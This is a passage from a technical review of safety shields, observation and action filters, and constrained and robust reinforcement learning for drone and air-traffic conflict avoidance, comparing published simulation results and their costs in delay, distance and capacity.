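Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes at each setting. The action filter made no statistically detectable difference to NMAC rates or minimum distances compared with the unfiltered policy, whatever the filter's $R_{\max}$. The observation filter did much better. The table gives its NMACs per episode with $R_{\max} = 0.7$.

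| Severity of degradation ($R$) | Unfiltered | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect navigation) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum distance between drones also rose, from 250 to 375 metres.

### How good is the observation filter?

The benefit under degraded navigation is too large to be chance. At $R = 0.25$, the rates correspond to about 19 NMACs in 100 episodes without the filter and two with it. The harm under perfect navigation is less certain, because it is based on about two NMACs without the filter and eight with it. If the filter made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. But an increase is plausible, because a drone that brakes for an exaggerated threat ahead can get in the way of the one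 behind. Zongo and Wei also saw more NMACs with the filter than without it at $R = 0$ when they set $R_{\max}$ to 1.

If the harm is real, the filter's value depends on how often navigation fails. If the table's figures are accurate, the filter adds 0.06 NMACs per episode when navigation is perfect and prevents 0.17 when $R = 0.25$. It would therefore reduce the total only if more than about a quarter of operations had navigation that degraded. A drone that could detect poor navigation might switch the filter on only when needed, but Zongo and Wei did not test this.

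The test also suits the filter unusually well, because the attacker makes drones look farther apart and the filter makes them look closer together. If the true severity and the filter's assumed severity are both 0.7, the two shifts are the same size and largely cancel out, so the policy receives distances close to the true ones. Ordinary errors from signals bouncing off buildings can point in any direction, so the filter would sometimes make drones look even closer when the error had already made them look too close.

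The 90 per cent reduction also comes from the best-balanced of five assumed severities. With $R_{\max} = 0.1$, the filter corrected too little, and the NMAC rate approached that of the unfiltered policy from $R = 0.25$ upwards. An operator would have to choose $R_{\max}$ without knowing the true severity. Zongo and Wei suggest values of 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs.

### Did the action filter disrupt the policy's plans?

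Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to time horizons. The barrier function predicts one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. They argue that the barrier-function filter breaks up these sequences by overriding single actions, while the observation filter leaves them intact. This is plausible because Sharifi and colleagues found that learned policies outperformed hand-made rules in similar traffic, so a filter built on a cruder method than the policy may replace good actions with worse ones.

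Some of the paper's results don't fit this explanation. For $R_{\max}$ up to 0.7, the override rate was relatively low, so the filter had few chances to disrupt anything. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and little real degradation, the override rate approached 100 per cent, yet the NMAC rate did not measurably change. If overriding the policy were harmful in itself, replacing nearly every action should have caused many more NMACs. Perhaps the filter slowed all the aircraft down, but the paper reports no flight times that could confirm this.

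Overrides can disrupt a policy that has a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a single drone controlled by a network that carries information from one decision to the next, in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. During an override, the network keeps updating its memory from a flight path that its own decisions did not produce. The drone was more likely to collide after the network regained control. The best of three redesigned networks reduced these later collisions by 74 per cent compared with the standard one.

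Zongo and Wei's policy has no memory of this kind. Every second, it chooses an action using only the current traffic and its own previous action. Conrad and colleagues assume, but did not test, that interruptions don't affect short-horizon policies without a memory. An override can still leave a drone in a position the policy would have avoided, but the policy can respond to it at the next decision.

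A road-traffic study gives better evidence that the one-second horizon matters. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested different action filters on the same unsafe driving policies, using maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Their own filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route, and limits how fast the smallest margin in that prediction can shrink. It prevented every collision, while existing filters either let vehicles collide, lost their safety guarantee or braked fully far more often.

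Overriding a finished policy can therefore work well, but Xu and colleagues' result doesn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, because some of the filters they compared also look beyond one step. Their filter also divides responsibility for each pair of vehicles between the two, so that their separate choices are safe together. It relies on accurate positions, reliable communication and vehicles that can stop, whereas Zongo and Wei's drones had inaccurate positions and couldn't fly slower than 7.5 metres per second.

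### When both drones brake

The action filter found a permitted action at nearly every decision, but NMACs still happened. One likely reason is that the filter, like the shield in the earlier airliner example, assumes the intruder will keep its speed. But the intruder is running the same filter and may brake at the same moment.

A crossing shows how this can fail. Two drones fly at 20 metres per second towards a point where their routes meet at right angles, and both will reach it at the same time. The filter's barrier function is

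$$h = |r|^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\,(r \cdot v),$$

with distances in metres, and $r$ and $v$ are the relative position and velocity. The last term lowers $h$ when the drones are closing, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. Zongo and Wei let $h$ shrink by at most a fifth per second. With $\alpha$ at 5 seconds and accurate positions, their formulas give the following sequence:

1. When the drones are about 450 metres apart, the filter stops both from accelerating.
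2. At about 390 metres, it stops both from holding their speed, so both brake.
3. Neither gains on the other, so they are still due to reach the crossing together.
4. Both slow to the minimum speed. Unless something breaks the symmetry, they collide.

The encounter was easy to resolve. If one drone had accelerated at 450 metres while the other braked, they would have passed more than 200 metres apart. If one had braked at 390 metres while the other held its speed, they would still have passed about 138 metres apart. The filter blocks the first solution because accelerating brings the drones closer in the next second, which supports Zongo and Wei's point about short horizons. But looking further ahead would not be enough, because a filter that predicted the whole encounter and still assumed a constant speed for the intruder could also make both drones brake.

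In the simulation, small differences between drones would usually break such a tie, and the policy has learned to coordinate. Zongo and Wei also don't report what happened before individual NMACs, so it is unclear how many followed this pattern.

The low rate of decisions without a permitted action is weak evidence that drones had a safe action available when they needed one. The rate would be close to zero even if the filter failed completely before every NMAC, leaving both drones with no permitted action for ten seconds. A ten-kilometre flight takes about 500 seconds, so 65 drones making one decision per second make roughly 32,000 decisions per episode. At 0.24 NMACs per episode, about five of those decisions, or 0.015 per cent, would have no permitted action.

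The published prediction formula also leaves out the minimum speed. If the software follows the formula, a command to slow down can pass the check even when the drone is already at the minimum of 7.5 metres per second and the command will have no effect. The filter would then record a permitted action when the drone had no way to avoid the conflict.

The choice of $\alpha$ may also explain part of the poor result. With $R_{\max} = 0.7$, the action filter's NMAC rate was moderate when $\alpha$ was 1 second, close to the unfiltered rate at 10 seconds and higher than it at 20, so a small $\alpha$ may have offered some benefit. Zongo and Wei contrast this with the observation filter, which performed about equally well at every value. However, the formulas that shift its positions and speeds do not contain $\alpha$, so this stability is little evidence of how robust the filter is to other design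 choices.

### A barrier function is not an aviation rule

Zongo and Wei's result applies to one hand-designed barrier function, and a shield built on published rules could behave differently. Right-of-way rules would settle the crossing above by making one drone brake while the other held its speed. The barrier function cannot assign those roles because it treats both drones alike. Right-of-way rules might also have reduced NMACs among 65 drones with faulty positions, but this is untested, and a large enough position error could make both drones misjudge which should give way.

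The drones also flew fixed routes and had only three speed commands. A shield that could turn an aircraft or change its level would have more ways to resolve a conflict and more ways to cause a new one. The results are therefore weak evidence for airliners, which controllers can instruct to turn or change level.

Zongo and Wei's policy also left few failures for a filter to prevent when navigation was accurate. It had about two near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 100 episodes, and preventing all of them would have been too small an improvement to distinguish from chance. A shield should help more when the policy is weak or the traffic is unfamiliar. Degraded navigation created more dangerous encounters, but it also gave the filter inaccurate data. No multi-aircraft test has yet combined a policy that often fails, accurate position data and a shield that enforces aviation rules.

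### Airliners among thunderstorms

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for filtering. Its simulated airliners all fly at 400 knots and at the same altitude through a square of airspace 200 nautical miles wide. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft can turn by up to 30 degrees to avoid moving storms and stay at least five miles from other aircraft. The full system, IDDPG-MAF, combines a policy for each aircraft with a filter called MAF-Net.

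Pang and colleagues trained the filter, MAF-Net, on labels from a rule before training the policy. The rule divides the compass into twelve sectors and labels a heading unsafe if it would bring the aircraft too close to another aircraft or a storm. Safe headings are labelled desired if they lie within 30 degrees of the direction to the exit, and undesired otherwise. MAF-Net replaces an unsafe heading with the nearest safe one, keeps a desired heading and penalises an undesired one.

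MAF-Net is a learned approximation of a rule-based shield. The network is a smoother filter than the rule, which lets the policy learn through it, but it may fail to reproduce the rule in some situations. To guarantee that the aircraft never flies a heading labelled unsafe, the network's output would have to be checked against the original rule.

The paper's headline compares over 99 per cent safe separation with 82 per cent for the "state-of-the-art baseline". That baseline is Fast Marching Tree (FMT), a path planner that involves no learning, so the comparison doesn't show what the filter adds. The paper also tested the learned system without MAF-Net, called IDDPG, and a more standard learning method, DDPG. These are the results of 100 runs with eight aircraft:

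| Method | Loss of separation between aircraft | Too close to a storm | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMT | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| DDPG | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| IDDPG, no filter | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| IDDPG-MAF | 0% | 1% | 99% |

IDDPG had no losses of separation between aircraft even without the filter, so its entire improvement over FMT on that measure came from the rest of the learned system. Storm violations fell from 5 to 1 per cent with the filter. If those figures represent five runs in 100 and one in 100, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

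The filter had a clearer effect on training. With MAF-Net, the rate of safety violations fell below 1 per cent after 3,000 training episodes and stayed there. Without it, the policy took 4,000 episodes to reach that level, and the rate sometimes rose above 1 per cent again after 14,000. Pang and colleagues did not test the finished policy with the filter removed, or add the filter to a policy trained without it, so it is unclear how much of the final result comes from overriding actions and how much from a better policy.

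The researchers trained versions with only one part of the filter. The version that only penalised undesired headings had a storm violation rate of 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without any filter. The version that only replaced unsafe headings learned fastest of the partial-filter versions. This fits the case for shielding, since replacing a dangerous action worked better here than discouraging a poor one, but each version also produced a different trained policy.

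The filtered system became less safe as aircraft positions became less predictable. Pang and colleagues added random errors to the distance flown in each 12-second step, which is normally about 1.3 nautical miles. When the typical error was half that distance, 1.5 per cent of cases had a loss of separation between aircraft and 95.5 per cent reached the exit. When the typical error equalled the full distance, losses of separation rose to 7.5 per cent and storm violations to 17.5 per cent, and only 75 per cent reached the exit. The test did not include an unfiltered system for comparison, so the filter may still have helped.

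The largest test had 45 aircraft in a square 600 nautical miles wide, or one per 8,000 square nautical miles. Traffic was denser in the test with eight aircraft, at one per 5,000. In the 45-aircraft test, 99 per cent of aircraft reached their exits, but the paper reports no separate rate for losses of separation at this size.

### Training for noise and lost messages

Training policies under bad conditions can also make them safer in those conditions without a shield. Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution*, simulated a ground-based service that resolves conflicts for drones and air taxis. They trained policies with position errors, lost messages and faulty sensors. In traffic that did not cooperate, the most resilient version had a third as many critical safety violations as one trained in ideal conditions.

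That gain came from training, so it is not evidence that shields improve safety. But the study does show a problem that also applies to shields, which look only a short time ahead. When drones flew among airliners and light aircraft, the service remained hazardous with a short look-ahead, which left too little time to react.

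## What does shielding cost in delay, distance and capacity?

A shield makes an aircraft fly farther or arrive later than necessary when it overrules an action that would have caused no problem, or replaces a dangerous action with a bigger manoeuvre than the situation needed. The pilot and controller may also have another instruction to handle. But Li and colleagues point out that a loss of separation can set off alerts that demand immediate action from controllers, and that near mid-air collisions (NMACs) lead to investigations. A fair estimate of the burden a shield adds therefore subtracts the disruption it prevents.

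### Where the costs come from

False alarms are the simplest source of added delay and distance. A shield that requires seven nautical miles of separation instead of five will needlessly move an aircraft when two are going to pass six apart. A shield that assumes straight flight will also react to an intruder that was about to turn away. Corrected position data can have the same effect. The drone observation filter, for example, may have caused extra NMACs when navigation was perfect.

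Repeated instructions use up shared resources, which Carvell and colleagues list as pilot attention, controller attention and radio time. If an instruction and its readback took ten seconds (an illustrative figure), a frequency could carry at most 360 instructions an hour, or six each for 60 aircraft. A shield that kept reversing an aircraft's turn would soon need more than six for that aircraft.

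Detours also expose other aircraft to more potential conflicts. On average, the number of aircraft in the air equals the departure rate multiplied by the flight time. If every flight takes 10 per cent longer, there are 10 per cent more aircraft aloft and about 21 per cent more pairs that could come into conflict. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found this kind of effect in simulation. In one example, an avoidance system called VICASMulti kept aircraft farthest apart but gave them the most winding paths. At 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, its inefficiency made encounters with several intruders more common. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that the rare collisions in their drone simulations had a similar cause. One drone's manoeuvre in dense traffic may have confused others or delayed their reactions.

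At worst, shielding can stop traffic from making progress. Choi and colleagues warn that conflicting safety constraints can cause gridlock, in which aircraft prevent each other from carrying out their tasks. In a livelock, aircraft keep manoeuvring but repeatedly return to their starting arrangement until they run out of fuel. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) compared several ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft moving on a graph. Livelocks occurred only with "implicit" resolution, which had patchy rules for handling simultaneous conflicts and was the least efficient method. The most efficient was strategic resolution, which solved the whole traffic scenario from start to end. Separate shields don't do this because they react to each conflict as it appears.

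### What to measure

No single number captures all of these costs:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Added track distance | Distance flown minus planned distance | Aircraft that slow down on their route |
| Airborne delay | Actual flying time minus planned flying time | Detours made up by flying faster |
| Ground delay | New departure time minus scheduled departure time | Everything after take-off |
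| Extra fuel | Fuel burnt minus fuel needed for the planned flight | Lateness and workload |
| Instructions per flight | Instructions issued divided by flights | The size of each manoeuvre |
| Throughput | Flights completed per hour | How long each flight took |
| Override rate | Share of decisions the shield changed | Whether the changes cost anything |

Chen and colleagues measure both kinds of delay. They also count the speed changes requested in the air, because manoeuvres use energy and add to pilots' workload. Their formulas set a negative delay to zero, so an early arrival does not offset a late one. The 2019 study of dense airspace instead divides the length of the path flown by the nominal distance.

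The override rate helps show how a shield behaves, but it doesn't measure delay, added distance or lost capacity. A shield could change half of a policy's actions by a few knots and barely delay anyone, or change one action and send an aircraft on a long detour.

A larger separation margin can reduce throughput even when no aircraft has to manoeuvre. If aircraft follow each other at speed $v$ and at least $d$ apart, at most $v/d$ can pass a point each hour. At 480 knots, this limit is 96 aircraft an hour with a spacing of five nautical miles and about 69 with a spacing of seven.

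### The price of each manoeuvre in the crossing example

In the crossing example, the shield allowed the ownship either to slow from 480 to 420 knots or to turn right by 20 degrees. If it slows until the closest point of approach (CPA), about five minutes later, and then speeds up again, it stays on its route but falls five miles behind, a delay of 38 seconds.

If it turns right instead, it flies 32 miles to the CPA, then turns back towards its route at the same angle and flies another 32. For two legs of length $L$ at an angle $\theta$ to the route, the added distance is

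$$2L(1-\cos\theta),$$

which comes to 3.9 miles, or 29 seconds at 480 knots. The slowdown therefore costs more time and the turn costs more distance. Neither figure gives the fuel burnt, which depends on the aircraft, its altitude and the wind.

The table adds two manoeuvres to the original list. The closest distances account for the return to the original speed or route, so they are slightly smaller than the distances predicted for the turns alone.

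| Manoeuvre | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Added distance (nautical miles) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 420 knots now | 6.4 | 0 | 38 |
| Turn right 20° now | 11.4 | 3.9 | 29 |
| Turn right 10° now | 7.4 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Turn right 20° after 150 seconds | 6.8 | 1.8 | 14 |

Suppose the designer adds a margin by raising the required separation from five miles to seven. The slowdown then fails the check, leaving only the 20-degree turn from the original actions. The added flight distance rises from zero to 3.9 miles, while the delay falls from 38 seconds to 29. In a study that recorded only delay, the more cautious shield would appear more efficient.

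Much of that extra flying comes from the short list of actions. A ten-degree turn also meets the seven-mile requirement, and it adds roughly a quarter as much flying as the 20-degree turn. A shield limited to coarse manoeuvres will often produce more separation than required.

If the shield waits, the late 20-degree turn adds more distance than an early ten-degree turn and leaves less separation. But some conflicts disappear without any action because the intruder turns or changes speed. If fewer than about 58 per cent of predicted conflicts persisted, waiting would add less distance on average, because the shield would make the larger turn only when it was needed. The best look-ahead time therefore depends partly on how predictable the traffic is.

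### Safety and efficiency on one chart

Designers can make almost any shield safer by making it more cautious. At the extreme, a shield could prevent every conflict in flight by keeping all aircraft on the ground. If a study tests two shields at one setting each, a difference in safety may mean only that their designers chose different margins.

The remedy is to run each shield over a range of settings and plot its safety against its operational penalty, meaning delay, extra distance or lost capacity. One setting is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The settings that no other setting beats in this way form the *Pareto frontier*, which gives the smallest penalty at each level of safety. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* draws a separate frontier for each take-off rate, so that readers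 don't mistake differences in traffic for differences in design.

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) makes a similar comparison for versions of the collision avoidance system ACAS X that tell aircraft to change speed, turn, climb or descend. It plots the alert rate against a risk ratio, where lower values are safer. It also separates encounters in which both aircraft carry the system from those in which only one does, since a manoeuvre may work less well when the other aircraft is not cooperating.

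Choi and colleagues' test with eight simulated drones is a small example of why both measures matter. The two rival methods violated the safety distance about equally often, but the drones reached every goal with a learned barrier function and only 93 per cent of goals with a hand-designed one. With the layered method, they reached every goal without a violation. But the paper reports each method at only one setting, and different tuning might have helped the other two.

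### A learned recovery switch

One way to reduce the disruption from shielding is to predict more accurately when an intervention is necessary. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests this on a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. It uses *runtime assurance*, in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a safe backup when necessary. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the mission.

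Such a switch usually opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the boundary. This rule ignores where the drone is going, so it opens the parachute on a drone flying safely alongside the boundary and may open it too late on one that the wind is pushing outwards.

Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when a drone should switch to its parachute. Their monitor combined the distance to the boundary, the drone's velocity and the wind in a weighted sum, which engineers could inspect more easily than a neural network. In training, the penalty was 1 point for leaving the box and $\alpha$ for opening the parachute. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, opening the parachute is worthwhile roughly when the chance of leaving exceeds 10 per cent. Changing $\alpha$ adjusts the trade-off between safety and parachute use.

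Training was difficult because the parachute could not be closed once opened. Reinforcement learning normally involves trying random actions, but even a 0.5 per cent chance of opening the parachute at each step would end about 92 per cent of 500-step flights early. In the first attempts, the monitor learned to open the parachute on every flight. The team solved this by first training the monitor on flights controlled by the fixed-distance switch.

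Lazarus and colleagues set the wind so that the unprotected drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights, so even a perfect switch would have to open the parachute about that often to keep the drone inside every time. They tested both switches in the same random winds and plotted how often each opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside. The learned switch consistently did better than the fixed-distance switch, though they published only the curves, without a table of values.

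This was an early result for one drone on one short mission, with no other traffic. The safety layer also learned a trade-off, since a large enough $\alpha$ would train the monitor to accept exits to avoid deploying parachutes. An air traffic shield could use a similar prediction to choose between permitted actions while keeping the separation minimum as a fixed rule.

### A shield that learns about the intruder

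A shield can also cause less delay, extra distance and lost capacity if it starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this while keeping a formal safety guarantee. Engineers prove in advance that the shield is safe for any correct limits on unknown quantities, such as the intruder's future altitude. During the flight, the shield uses measurements to tighten those limits, which permits more actions.

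Measurements contain errors, so each tighter limit has some chance of being wrong. The shield has a *safety budget*, a cap on the total chance of a mistake, and every update uses part of it. A learned policy decides when to update. It has no access to the measured values before deciding, because it could then select readings that happened to favour a relaxed limit.

In the aircraft experiment, the ownship and one intruder approach each other in a vertical plane and meet after 40 seconds. Each second, the ownship chooses a vertical acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared. The paper gives the required vertical gap as 500 metres in one place and 200 in another, but only 200 fits its other numbers.

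The non-adaptive shield assumes the intruder could end up anywhere within 2,000 metres above or below the ownship's starting altitude. To guarantee a 200-metre gap, the ownship must be able to climb or descend 2,200 metres in time. At full acceleration it can cover 2,400 metres in 40 seconds, so it can fly level for less than two seconds before it has to commit to an extreme manoeuvre.

The adaptive shield measures the intruder's altitude and vertical speed. It also checks for evidence that the intruder follows collision avoidance rules, which here means never accelerating towards the ownship's starting altitude. Half of the simulated intruders do. Radio calls provide one signal of compliance after 5 seconds, and the flight path provides another after 10. Each signal mistakes a non-compliant intruder for a compliant one once in 10,000 cases. The shield needs both signals because the allowed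 probability of error is one in ten million per encounter. Each detects a compliant intruder 90 per cent of the time, so both do so in 81 per cent of cases. With 30 seconds left, recognising compliance reduces the intruder's predicted possible movement towards the ownship by 1,350 metres.

The agents earned 10 points for keeping the required gap and lost 30 for failing to. They also lost points for straying from their original altitude and gained a small bonus for recognising a compliant intruder. The published results are averages over three training runs. The last column is an estimate of the score without the points for keeping or losing the gap, assuming about 250 test encounters per run.

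| Agent | Total score | Failures in testing | Score apart from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 6.7 | 25 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive shield | 6.6 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Non-adaptive shield | 4.5 | 0 | −5.5 |

The adaptive shield appears to add safety with almost no loss in total score, but only because the unshielded agent lost about four points per encounter through its failures. Without those failures, the unshielded agent would have scored well above both shielded agents. Adaptation recovered roughly a third of the points lost with the non-adaptive shield. That estimate is uncertain because the compliance bonus could be worth up to about six points in an encounter, so some of the difference may come from recognising compliance more often rather than from gentler flying.

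Feng and colleagues also varied the safety budget. The adaptive agent scored 6.0 with a budget of one in a billion, 8.9 with one in a thousand and 10.1 with one in ten, and had no failures at any setting. The smallest budget is too small to infer compliance even from both signals, yet the agent still scored higher than with the non-adaptive shield, so much of the benefit seems to come from measuring altitude and speed. A large budget is still risky. In one of the paper's train-braking experiments, a budget of one in ten led to an average of 124 crashes during training.

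Computation took only about one millisecond per decision. The flight model is unrealistic because it includes only one intruder and puts no limit on the ownship's vertical speed, which could reach 120 metres per second in a full climb. The guarantee also depends on assumed error rates for the compliance signals.

### Costs that the air traffic studies leave out

None of the air traffic studies discussed here reported delay, distance and instructions for the same policy with and without a rule-based shield. Choi and colleagues come closest, reporting travel times for each training method, but they kept the shield on in every test.

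Zongo and Wei give no flight times or throughput for either of their filters. They expect the observation filter to make drones slow down earlier and more often, but leave measuring this effect to future work. The effect could be large. At their middle setting, the filter makes two drones appear up to 84 metres closer together than their reported positions. If drones on one route cruised at 20 metres per second and kept an apparent gap of 100 metres, they would be 184 metres apart when navigation was accurate, and the maximum flow would fall from 720 drones an hour to 391. The trained policy does not hold a fixed gap, so these figures only illustrate the possible scale.

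Carvell and colleagues say that research on learned controllers also often leaves out the aim of giving each aircraft as few instructions as possible. Better technology may eventually ease the load on radio frequencies, but they expect such changes to come slowly, because new systems have to meet safety requirements and it is hard to make every aircraft carry new equipment.

Shielding can also expose people on the ground to more noise. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) describes air-taxi policies trained to balance separation against noise and energy use, and reports a trade-off between separation and noise. A shield that resolved a conflict by sending an air taxi lower over houses could add almost no delay or distance but still make the flight less acceptable to residents.

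## How do shields compare with other ways to make learning safe?

Engineers can also make a learned controller safer by changing how it learns, or by giving the network a smaller part of the job. Useful points of comparison are what each method guarantees, what traffic model it needs, whether engineers must retrain the policy, and whether a person can read the reason for an action.

A rule-based shield works on a finished policy, and its reason for blocking an action fits on one line, such as "predicted distance 2.8 miles, minimum 5". It guarantees only that every action the aircraft flies has passed the check, provided that some action can pass. The check is only as good as its prediction of where the traffic will go. Control barrier functions, reachability and observation filters also work on finished policies, but their reasons are harder to understand.

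### Reward penalties

The simplest alternative is to penalise unsafe behaviour in training. Li and colleagues call flight safety an absolute requirement and a legal obligation, but their training objective represents it as penalties, such as 1 point for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

Such numbers are hard to choose. In the mixed-fleet study by Sharifi and colleagues, a delivery drone loses 1 point for an NMAC and 0.0001 points for each three-second step of flying time. Ignoring discounting, saving one step offsets about a one-in-10,000 chance of an NMAC. A drone that is still flying after 18 minutes also loses 1 point, so the penalty for arriving too late is the same as for coming within 100 metres of another drone. Few people would write a rule that treats the two as equally bad, but this is easy to overlook in a reward function with five terms.

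Engineers can't predict the resulting NMAC rate from the size of the penalty, so they have to train the policy, count the failures and train again if there are too many.

### Constrained learning

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the cost of unsafe behaviour from the reward and puts a limit on it:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, such as the number of losses of separation, and $d$ is the limit. The most common way to solve this, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is to combine the two into

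$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of cost, and the algorithm sets its size during training. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$, raising it while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it while the cost is below the limit.

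An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary learning favors the first because its reward is higher, but constrained learning rules it out because its cost exceeds the limit. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from each reward puts the second policy ahead when $\lambda$ exceeds 20/7 (about 2.9).

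A limit on average cost does not limit the cost of each flight, as the same example shows. If the controller may pick one of the two policies at random before each flight, the best mixture uses the first policy on three flights in seven. This brings the average cost to exactly 8, which meets the limit, and raises the average reward from 70 to about 79. But 43 per cent of flights then use a policy whose expected cost is one and a half times the limit.

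In theory, a limit of zero closes this gap, but only if training brings the average cost down to zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that practically no flight has a violation.

In an example from flight planning, it did not. In *Aircraft Trajectory Planning for Climate Hotspot Avoidance Considering Air Traffic Complexity*, Baneshi, Cerezo Magaña and colleagues trained a policy to adjust planned flights over Europe. The objective was to make traffic less complex to manage, and the constraint, with a cost limit of zero, was to avoid climate hotspots, areas where emissions have an unusually strong warming effect. The hotspots were fictitious. Each aircraft could change its speed by Mach 0.03 or its altitude by 2,000 feet. The table gives the changes from the original flight plans over 100 test sets of 90 to 120 flights.

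| Training aim | Hotspot violations | Traffic complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce complexity only | −33.3% | −46.9% |
| Avoid hotspots only | −98.1% | +12.3% |
| Reduce complexity with a hotspot limit of zero | −84.2% | −49.9% |

The constrained policy left 15.8 per cent of the violations, about eight times as many as the policy that only had to avoid hotspots, so most of the remaining violations could have been avoided with the same manoeuvres. Baneshi and colleagues present the result as a good balance between two aims. That is reasonable for climate effects, but the same result would be a failure if the constraint were a separation minimum.

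Separation would probably also be harder to learn this way than hotspot avoidance, because it depends on the actions of two aircraft rather than one.

Constrained learning also allows violations during training, though these do no harm in a simulator. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such violations are inevitable when an agent has to learn from experience which actions are allowed.

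Limits on averages suit quantities that people judge by their average, such as delay. A designer could use constrained learning to keep average delay within a limit and a shield to check separation at every step.

### Training against false positions

Zongo and colleagues train drone policies to cope with faulty satellite navigation. They treat the problem as a game in which an attacker changes the observations, within a set limit, to harm the drones as much as possible. Training a second network to play the attacker can be unstable, so they approximate the worst change directly from the slope of the critic's value estimate, which shows how small changes in the observation affect the expected reward.

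They also penalise the policy for acting differently on true and false observations of the same traffic. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{q_a},$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of action $a$ in the two cases. Suppose that with true positions a policy brakes with a probability of 80 per cent, holds with 15 and accelerates with 5. If false positions change these to 20, 50 and 30, the divergence is 0.84. If they change only to 75, 18 and 7, it is 0.007.

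Zongo and colleagues proved that keeping this divergence small bounds the expected loss of performance. The bound applies to average performance, not to individual flights, and only when errors stay within the modelled limit. A small divergence also doesn't mean an action is safe. For example, a policy that accelerates into a conflict whether or not the position data it receives is accurate has zero divergence.

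The argument for robust training is that bad data also undermines many runtime checks. Zongo and colleagues point out that control barrier functions often need accurate positions and a known model of the aircraft's motion, and that these assumptions fail when satellite navigation fails. A rule-based shield has the same weakness. Robust training makes the policy less sensitive to such errors, but a new kind of error may require new training. Zongo and Wei see runtime layers as either a complement to robust training or a substitute for it.

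### Learning that tunes a geometric method

Another approach leaves the manoeuvre to a formula and lets a network choose the settings. The formula in this case is *Modified Voltage Potential* (MVP), in which aircraft repel each other at their predicted closest point. For the earlier crossing example, with two airliners at 480 knots and a five-mile minimum, it works like this:

1. MVP predicts the closest point of approach (CPA), which is 285 seconds ahead at a distance of 2.8 miles.
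2. It finds the shortest way out of the intruder's protected zone, a shift of 2.2 miles directly away from the intruder.
3. It divides that shift by the time left, which gives a change in velocity of 27 knots.
4. It adds the change to the ownship's velocity. The ownship slows to 461 knots and turns right by 2.4 degrees.

The aircraft then pass five miles apart, or about seven if the intruder makes the opposite change, as MVP assumes. The shield in the same example could only approve actions from a short list, so the options were slowing by 60 knots or turning by 20 degrees. With several intruders, MVP adds up their repulsions, and those from opposite sides can cancel out.

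Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to set two things for each manoeuvre: MVP's look-ahead time, from 0 to 600 seconds, and whether MVP may change heading, speed or altitude. The only reward was a penalty for losses of separation anywhere in the airspace. By the end of training, the network used all three kinds of change in about half of cases, with an average look-ahead of 137 seconds. In most of the others, it used only heading and speed changes, with a look-ahead of 512 seconds. In effect, it resolved distant conflicts with small changes in heading and speed and reserved climbs and descents for urgent ones.

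The tests simulated drones with a minimum horizontal separation of 50 metres, at densities of 288, 576 and 863 aircraft in 144 square nautical miles. At every density, the tuned method had fewer losses of separation than MVP with a fixed 300-second look-ahead, even though the network had trained only at the middle density. It also produced more conflicts and longer flights. Each density had only three test scenarios, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

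In earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, a network that resolved conflicts by itself prevented fewer losses of separation than the geometric method MVP in dense traffic, although it dealt with severe conflicts sooner in lighter traffic. They concluded that learning should improve geometric methods instead of replacing them.

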